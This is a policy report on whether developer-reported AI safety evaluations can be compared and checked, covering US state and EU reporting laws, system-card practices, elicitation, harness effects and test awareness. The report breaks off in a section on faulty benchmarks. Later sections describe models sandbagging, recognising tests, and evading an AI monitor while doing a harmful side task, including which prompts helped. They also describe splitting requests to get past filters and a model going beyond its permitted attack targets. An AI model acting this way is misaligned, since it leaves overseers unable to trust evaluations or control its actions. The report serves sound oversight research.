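# Comparability and verifiability of developer-reported AI safety evaluation results

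## What developers report about their safety tests, and why regulators use it

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. For example, they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or escape its developer's control. Developers began doing this voluntarily, but California and the European Union now require the largest ones to report on such tests, and New York and Illinois will follow. Public officials assessing the dangers of a new model therefore usually start from the developer's own account of tests it chose, ran and graded.

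A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or behaves unsafely, under stated conditions. Some are exams, such as a few hundred multiple-choice questions on virology. Others put the model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a *system card* that describes the tests, the results and the *safeguards*, which are measures to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training and filters. Some firms call this document a "model card" or "model report". A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which abilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A *threshold* is the level of ability at which that policy requires action.

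### From a test to a published sentence

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from spring 2025, is one example of what developers report. Google's framework sets a "critical capability level" for hacking, which a model reaches if it can significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks, to the point of cutting an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. Nobody can measure that directly without letting people carry out attacks, so developers typically give the model practice exercises in which it must find and exploit a flaw in a computer system, and count how many it solves. Google also sets a lower threshold as an early warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that California's governor requested, quotes Google as saying that the model had "passed our early warning alert threshold" and that revisions over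 the next few months might reach the critical level.

Google made every choice behind that result: which harm to test for, which exercises would stand in for it, what tools and how many attempts the model would get, where to set the early-warning threshold, and how to word the outcome. The published sentence gives only the conclusion, so a reader who wants to check it has to look for the rest elsewhere.

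Other firms use other scales. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its newest model "Medium" for weapons, hacking and autonomy. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help in making known biological threats, which would put them over its "High" threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's safety levels. At the time, it applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's warning concerned novices making known biological threats, while Anthropic's concerned people with some technical training, four classes of weapon, and their use as well as their production. An official could not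 tell from these two statements which company's model was closer to being dangerous.

### Comparable and verifiable

Two results are *comparable* when the difference between them reflects the models rather than how the firms tested them. A result is *verifiable* when someone other than the developer can confirm or refute it. To see how these properties differ, suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each test a model on 100 hacking exercises. Alder reports 62 solved and Birch reports 48.

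In the first scenario, both firms bought the same exercises from the same contractor under a secrecy agreement. They used the same *harness* (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test) and allowed one attempt per exercise. Apart from luck, the gap of 14 then reflects the models, so the results are comparable. But the exercises are secret, and both firms tested versions they never released. No outsider can repeat either test, so neither result is verifiable.

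Suppose both firms publish everything, including the exercises and harness, and anyone can rent the exact models they tested. Outsiders rerun the tests and verify both results, 62 percent for Alder and 48 percent for Birch. But the published details show that Alder gave its model ten attempts at each exercise and counted a success if any of them worked, while Birch allowed one attempt. If a model solves an exercise with probability p on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10. If all the exercises are equally hard, Alder's 62 percent implies a p of only about 9 percent. Real exercises vary in difficulty, so Alder's single-attempt score could be anywhere from about 9 to 62 percent, and the verified results don't show whether its model is better at hacking than Birch's, which scored 48 percent.

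In the first case, a reader would know that Alder and Birch had tested in the same way only because they said so. To judge whether two results are comparable, readers often have to trust descriptions that nobody outside the developers can verify.

### Who must publish what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Anyone who has trained such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing a new one or a substantially modified one. The basic report has seven items, none of which concerns safety tests: the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages,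 the types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use.

Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must report test results. Such a firm must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the duty. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies may meet both cut-offs now, though the number could grow quickly by 2030.

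The reporting duty has two limits. First, developers must report only tests for "catastrophic risk," which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Second, a developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. For models they use in-house, large developers instead send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. California exempts those summaries from its public records law, so state officials may have evidence about a model that outside researchers cannot see.

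New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier developers who make their models available in the state. It excludes companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 uses the same cut-offs and is the only one of the three laws to add yearly independent audits.

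| Law | Whose test results it covers | Start date | What the developer must disclose about tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same cut-offs | 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California |
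| Illinois, SB 315 | Same cut-offs | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Largely the same, with machine-readable summaries |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue cut-off | 2 August 2025 | Full report to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where needed |

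The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is less clear than the table suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the reports among the duties that begin in 2028. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, the clauses on frameworks and audits include the 2028 date, but the clause on transparency reports has no date of its own. The difference may matter little in practice, since the same firms already report under California's SB 53. The engrossed text also contains a requirement that SB 53 lacks, that large developers supply their summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would let an analyst load many firms' results into one table, but it would not make the entries comparable.

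The European Union takes a different approach, regulating testing as well as reporting. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, a report on each model covering its evaluations and the firm's reasons for judging the risk acceptable. They publish a summary only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

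SB 53 sets no standard comparable to the European one. It defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "assessment". It sets no minimum number of questions or attempts, names no tests, and leaves the thresholds to the developer. A firm must summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If one firm puts fifty questions to its model, once and without tools, and another spends three months on the same risk with hired biologists, both meet the publishing duty as long as each has followed its own framework. The legislature seems to have wanted more, since one of the act's findings calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The operative clauses make reporting mandatory and ban materially false statements, but they do not standardise reporting. The law merely encourages firms to match the industry's best practice in what they disclose.

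These state duties could still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that no federal statute yet overrides state AI laws. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

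### "Trust but verify"

California's decision to settle for disclosure goes back to September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, that bill would have required safety procedures before training began and annual outside audits. Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The study produced the California Report of June 2025, whose motto was "trust but verify".

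Bommasani and colleagues start from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier international scientific report. Lawmakers who act early, on thin evidence, may pass rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence and AI abilities then jump, it may be too late to prepare. They also cannot easily write safety tests into law, because the tests are not good enough yet. Bommasani and colleagues describe evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc" and find no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. Meanwhile, the developers have the models, the staff and the results. The researchers therefore recommend "evidence-generating policy", which would protect employees who speak up, give outside researchers access, collect reports of things that go wrong, and make firms disclose what they know.

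The case for verifying what developers report draws on the history of other industries. Bommasani and colleagues note that the suppression of independent research on tobacco narrowed consumers' choices and undermined state policies to protect them, and that the energy industry documented the risks of climate change internally. They argue that a firm can have both the best expertise on a danger and a reason to keep quiet about it, and that outside checks let the state use that expertise without depending on the firm's candour. They do not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

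The study called for verification, but it relied heavily on developers' system cards that it had no means of verifying. It used them, including the statements by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic quoted above, to show that the risk from weapons had grown between its draft in March 2025 and its final version in June.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an experiment that trusts companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Two of the report's contributors have close ties to the subject. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar, who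 worked on both reports, has since joined Anthropic. By contrast, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

The text of SB 53 supports the critics on this point, since it doesn't require anyone outside the firm to look at a test. California's government has been moving toward the critics' position. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that under these recommendations the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development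 and use. Until legislators act on them, the developer's own report remains the main evidence the public has.

### What an analyst has to ask

An analyst at a state agency may need to check one important result in a new system card, such as a claim that the model falls below the firm's threshold for biological weapons. It makes sense to take the questions in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones hardly worth asking.

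1. Which model did the developer test, and how hard did it push? The version on sale may differ from the version in the test, and any score depends on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most a model can do with prompts, tools, repeated attempts, extra training and money.
2. Can she rely on the score? Luck, faulty questions or leaked answers can all distort it, and so can a model's ability to recognise a test, which Bommasani and colleagues warn may lead developers to underestimate the harm a model could do once in use.
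3. What did the developer compare the score with? A result of 40 percent means little without a *baseline*, the score of human experts or of people working without the model.
4. How does this system card measure up against other firms' cards, and what do reviewers who read many of them usually find missing?
5. Did the developer follow a standard template, such as STREAM, a 2025 checklist of what a system card should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark?
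6. Has anyone outside the firm repeated the test, or carried out an *audit*, an independent examination with access to non-public information?
7. Is there an *attestation*, meaning a signed statement or a technical proof that the firm ran this test on this model and got this result?
8. What would the firm stand to lose if the claim were false?
9. Given all of that, how much weight can the result bear in the decision she has to make?

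## Which model was tested, and how hard it was pushed

An analyst reading a system card first has to find out whether the tested model is the one the developer now sells, and then how hard the developer tried to get a high score. A developer that makes little effort will get low scores on dangerous abilities, and low scores let it release the model with few precautions.

### Snapshots, updates and corrections

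Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. They may run some safety tests on an early snapshot and others on the last one, and the training in between can make the model better or worse at the skills being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says at the start of its catastrophic risk findings that Anthropic ran all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that some results came from earlier snapshots. Some of the biology tests were prone to refusals, which lower a score, so Anthropic took "several scores" from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy without the safety measures that make a model refuse. The experts who probed the model by hand also generally used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic calls representative. An analyst who read only the first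 statement would attribute some of these results to the wrong snapshot.

The difference between the earlier copy and the final model could matter in two of the affected tests, which required the model to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus from start to finish. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and it reports 0.81 and 0.87. If the final model were slightly weaker than the earlier copy, the first score could fall below 0.80. That would not have changed Anthropic's decision, since the company already applies the safeguards for its lower biological threshold. For the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic ran the automated tests on the final version.

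An early snapshot can also be stronger than the released model. Anthropic replaced the 5.1 models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a system card review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR had received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is the safer mistake, because if it falls short of a threshold, the weaker released model probably does too. A pass for a weaker early version would prove little about the final model.

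In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared the published safety tests of eight developers. It recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final rounds of biological and chemical tests on the released version, but had no such record for Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Even when the final round used the released version, some of the published results may not have, because a card can also include results from earlier rounds, as the one for Mythos 5.1 does.

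Models also change after release. Sometimes the developer issues a new report, as OpenAI did on 7 October 2026 with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of two models. California's law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model. But a developer can change the filters and hidden instructions around a model without retraining it, which makes it less obvious that the old results no longer apply.

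When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the model's original card announced a safeguard that users would not see, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If someone asked for certain kinds of help with building advanced AI, Anthropic would quietly alter the request or adjust the model's internal signals to make its help less effective. After an outcry, Anthropic withdrew the safeguard within 48 hours and began openly sending such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on that kind of work in the first two days could have measured a deliberately weakened model without knowing it.

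Anthropic then rewrote the card's description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the old one. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) made further corrections. The risk from misaligned behaviour had been "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body of the card, and the card had described a change to one benchmark's grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests. An analyst should therefore note the date of her copy and check its change log before quoting a result.

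Developers also extend results from one product to another. 4o4 AI, a website that summarised the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, quotes OpenAI as generally treating GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, a variant that uses extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra power could materially change the risk. The weakness is that the evidence comes from the less powerful setting, so OpenAI has to judge in advance which dangers the extra power would increase.

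### One model under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have different safeguards but identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra filters for biology and hacking. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, only to people and organisations it has vetted. The 5.2 models follow the same pattern. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2 as available only to verified organisations and, through a security product, to Anthropic's business customers.

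For hacking, Anthropic tested only Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off. In one exercise, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. The exercise left out some of the browser's defences, including the barrier that isolates each web page from the rest of the computer. Anthropic gives no hacking scores for Fable 5.1, the version that most people can use. It reasons that Fable 5.1 would score about the same as the older Opus 4.8, because the filters consistently caught the requests in all these tests and passed them to that model.

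This argument holds only as long as the filters catch the requests, and a determined attacker would word them differently from a benchmark, so Anthropic hired outsiders to try to get past the filters. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, Trajectory Labs never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions its testers produced one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much without Fable's help. To judge the hacking risk from Fable 5.1, an analyst needs both Opus 4.8's scores, which are in a different card, and the results of these attempts to defeat the filters.

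In the chapter on harmful requests, the same two names mean something else. Where Anthropic distinguishes them there, "Mythos 5.1" stands for the model as software developers reach it, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). "Fable 5.1" stands for the model on Anthropic's own website, claude.ai, with a nearly final system prompt. The chapter's main table nonetheless lists both settings under Fable 5.1. It gives the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without helping:

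| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 5 without a system prompt but better with the website's system prompt. Its rate of harmful answers falls about elevenfold, from 5.33 percent to 0.47 percent, with no change in the model. Neither test included the live filters that Anthropic adds in its products, so neither rate exactly reflects what customers would encounter. An analyst could not compare another firm's single refusal rate with either figure without knowing whether that firm had used a system prompt.

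Anthropic inferred in its announcement of the first of these pairs, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that Fable 5 would be about as well-behaved as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. For the 5.1 pair, Anthropic also tested the whole product, including its filters, and found a small difference. Once a filter passes a conversation to an older model, the rest of the conversation is handled by that model, which is somewhat more prone to misbehave, so products with the same weights can still behave differently.

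### Tests with and without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards measures what it could do for someone who got past them, either with a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into answering) or by stealing the weights. An official deciding how well a firm must guard its weights needs this result. Testing with the safeguards on measures what a user can get from the product as sold, which is the result an official needs to judge what the public can do with the model today.

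*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most developers reported tests of their models either with safeguards on or with them off, but not both. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without explaining the term, and published no tests with safeguards on. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards on. Meta published one vague sentence on weapons, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for its R1 model.

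The researchers then asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, worded mildly enough to avoid refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 percent correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent. Next they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three with fewer than 15 percent. A reader who saw only the knowledge results would have thought o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous, while one who saw only the refusal results would have put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew far less.

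The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a stand-in. They chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance only to illustrate the method, and they do not claim to have measured the real risk from any of the four models. Their case for reporting both results doesn't depend on those figures. A model that knows little can look safe even if its safeguards are poor, and the developer would discover the poor safeguards only when a later version knew more.

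The newest system cards are clearer about which model was tested. Anthropic now reports hacking ability without safeguards and separately tests how well the filters hold. But a developer may test the product as sold, the released model without the filters around it, or a helpful-only copy that barely refuses anything. One paragraph in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers two of these. Anthropic tested whether the model would help with malicious computer tasks "without the additional safeguards we apply in production", then used a helpful-only variant to test how well it could run a covert influence campaign. A reader who assumed both results came from the same model would be mixing one that still refuses some requests with one that Anthropic altered to refuse less.

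OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test OpenAI built to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. Sol, "without production safeguards", did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results gives the safeguard condition only for Sol. If both models ran without safeguards, the improvement is in the model, but if only Sol did, some of it may come from Astra's safeguards. An analyst would have to find out which before citing the two numbers as evidence that Astra is better behaved.

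### What a failed test shows

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, it can do that task, unless the grading was wrong or the answers had leaked. A failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model didn't manage the task with the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts the developer gave it. A criminal with the same model and more patience might get further. Elicitation therefore matters most for the results that developers use to argue that a model is safe.

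The number of attempts is the easiest part to calculate. The formula from the Alder and Birch example, written for any number k of independent attempts, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt, is 5 percent. With ten attempts, it has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and with a hundred, about 99 percent. A developer that allowed ten attempts would therefore see only failures about 60 percent of the time, even though the model could do the task. The developer would need to allow 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

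Real attempts are rarely independent, and some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries. If a model solves ten of 100 tasks half the time and never solves the other ninety, its single-attempt score is 5 percent, as before. After a hundred attempts at each task it will have solved about ten, but the formula would predict 99. An analyst can't tell from an average score alone how much repetition would help, and needs the results for different numbers of attempts.

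Which score is relevant also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once which attempt worked, so the score after many attempts is the one that matters for hacking. Someone with a hundred recipes for a toxin has to test them in a laboratory to find the one that works, so the single-attempt score is closer to the real danger.

Some published scores already include repeated attempts. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, lists a score of 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). By the formula, that score is compatible with a single-attempt rate as low as 70 percent. He also lists a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into an attack. On the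 same benchmark, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 of 16 milestones and produced a complete attack in 222 of 410 runs. Until the analyst knows which measure OpenAI's 100 percent refers to and how many attempts it includes, she can't say which model is better at developing attacks.

Prompting a model to continue can also raise its score within a single attempt. Anthropic ran ExploitBench in two ways. In the first, the model made one uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns and could stop at any point. In the second, if the model stopped early without a complete attack, the harness automatically sent a stock message telling it to keep trying. The average rose from 11.80 milestones in the first setup to 12.61 in the second.

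Better prompts can make a larger difference. In another test, Anthropic told its models to complete a harmful side task on a Linux computer while a second AI system watched for suspicious behaviour. Automatically searching for better prompts markedly raised the rate of undetected success for every model but one. With the best prompts, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in about 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, the rate was 13 percent, because the second system could read the reasoning. A developer that had tested only with extended reasoning would have reported the lower number. Anthropic found that the best prompts limited each turn to a brief fixed format and forbade any mention of the side task.

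Developers sometimes suspect that their own tests understated a model's abilities. On Anthropic's test of diagnosing real faults in its software, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic says this may be because the new model tended to make shorter investigations on the same budget, but it doubts that the shorter investigations changed the score much. Even the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of Anthropic's biology tasks.

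Outside testers work under tighter limits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release but received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such evaluations, an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days. A finding that outsiders "did not observe" an ability means less after four days than after twenty, so the card should state how long they had.

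Few cards have described elicitation well. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM checklist to assess three of the most detailed cards of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of how the developer had elicited the results on any biological or chemical benchmark.

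### The software around the model

The clearest measurements of a harness's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules by trial and error. It tests general capability, not weapons or hacking skills. Scores depend on how efficiently the model plays compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark because its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old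 material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark published results for two harnesses on games it does not release in full. Its Standard harness treats all firms' models alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer built for its model. ARC Prize ran each at six levels of reasoning effort:

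| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the reasoning effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly mattered, and Astra did better with no extra reasoning than under the Standard harness at full effort. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. An outsider with a modest budget would therefore have got better results with the Provider Adapter than a careful tester using the Standard harness.

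ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness makes different firms' results more comparable, while the other result is a better guide to what one model can do when used as its developer intended. Readers can easily mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7 percent.

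Strands Agents, the makers of an open-source toolkit for AI agents, claim that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95 percent with their harness, compared with its official score of 30.16 percent. They were promoting their product, so an analyst should treat the figure as unconfirmed. If it is right, Claude Opus 5 is level with Astra under their harness, although its official score puts it far behind.

The same weaknesses could affect safety tests in which a model works for hours on a task such as breaking into a network, because the model has to remember what it has already tried. OpenAI investigated the puzzle scores because they seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A low score on a hacking test, however, is good news for a developer deciding whether to release a model, so the developer does not have the same reason to look for a faulty setting.

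### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation assumes that a model behaves as it would elsewhere, which may not be true if the model can tell it is being tested. Small signs can reveal the test, such as files or tool responses that don't fit together. The model might then follow its rules more carefully than it would with a real user, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases, the developer's reported results would make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

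OpenAI now openly acknowledges that its models can detect safety tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Decoder in early December, describes how OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by having AI agents search for misbehaviour. Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, described the problem more strongly in a statement quoted by NPR, writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where models believe nobody is watching.

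The available figures on models' awareness that they are being tested are hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this awareness in 41.1 percent of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on awareness. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz concluded from Google's safety report on its newest model at the start of October that awareness was much higher than before and that the evidence on whether it changed the results was mixed.

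Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 mentioned the possibility of a test about as often as earlier models did. That measure misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal signals at a given word into a plain-language description. In one scenario, a simulated user relied on the model for emotional support over many months. The model behaved well, steering the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but at several points the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model's written reasoning briefly raised the possibility of a role-play, but only much later.

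These transcripts do not show how the model would have treated a real person. Anthropic took most of them from a set its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and it read the signals from an early snapshot, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common test awareness is in the released model. In some cases, the model treated a scenario as fake, recognised that it was a test of whether it would refuse, and complied with the harmful request anyway, so test recognition can make a model look worse as well as better.

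Anthropic had an AI grader read 500 transcripts from the biology tests and 300 from the hacking tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. None scored above 1 out of 10. Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight", and because it relies on the text, a model that held back without writing anything about it could have passed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. If he is right, a model that adapts to a test is probably trying to pass it rather than to conceal a plan, though its score would still be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

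A model could also evade pre-release tests by misbehaving very rarely. Under the attempts formula, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss a harmful behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 about 90 percent of the time, yet that behaviour would occur regularly across millions of users. To check whether its models could act at a chosen low rate, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action 1 percent of the time. Without a source of randomness or a procedure to follow, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples, when it should have done so about 40 times. Models that can't control their behaviour this finely are unlikely to evade tests this way for now.

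### What a system card has to state

For the first check, an analyst needs these facts about each result:

- The exact version tested, and whether it is the one on sale. If it isn't, she needs to know what changed afterwards and whether the developer expects the released model to be stronger or weaker.
- Whether the test covered the product as sold, the released model without its filters, or a helpful-only copy, and whether there was a system prompt.
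- Which products the result applies to, and the reasons for extending it to any that the developer did not test.
- The date of the card and of any later change to the model or its safeguards.

The second check requires a description of the effort:

- The harness, including tools and how the model keeps track of earlier work, and the level of reasoning effort.
- The number of attempts at each task, and whether the score counts one success in several or the average.
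- The time, turns or money allowed for each attempt, and how long any outside testers had.
- The prompts and extra training the developer tried, with the scores before and after.
- Any refusals, signs of sandbagging or signs that the model recognised the test.

The ExploitBench result for Mythos 5.1 meets most of these requirements. Anthropic states that it used the released model with safeguards off, the benchmark authors' own harness, a limit of 300 turns and five trials for each software flaw. It reports scores with and without the message to keep trying, and warns that they may not be comparable with scores from other firms' products. The virology scores from the same card do less well on the first check, because Anthropic says that "several" came from an earlier copy but does not say which.

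When a card omits these details, the analyst should still take a high score on a dangerous ability seriously, because more effort could only have raised it. She should treat a low score as a minimum and ask the developer for the missing information before accepting the score as evidence that the model falls below a threshold. Even then, she relies on the developer's word about which model it tested, unless an outsider repeats the test or the developer supplies a technical proof.

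## Whether the score can be relied on

A score can mislead an analyst even if she knows which model the developer tested and how much effort the developer put into testing it. The score depends on the questions, the answer format, the marking rules, and chance, and her interpretation of it depends on the people whose results she compares it with.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

The best-documented case of a faulty test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI used it in its safety assessment of o3 to help judge how much a model could speed up AI research, although it doesn't test anything dangerous in itself. Each problem comes from a public software project. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and it passes only if the new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI had three engineers check each candidate problem before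 releasing the set in 2024.

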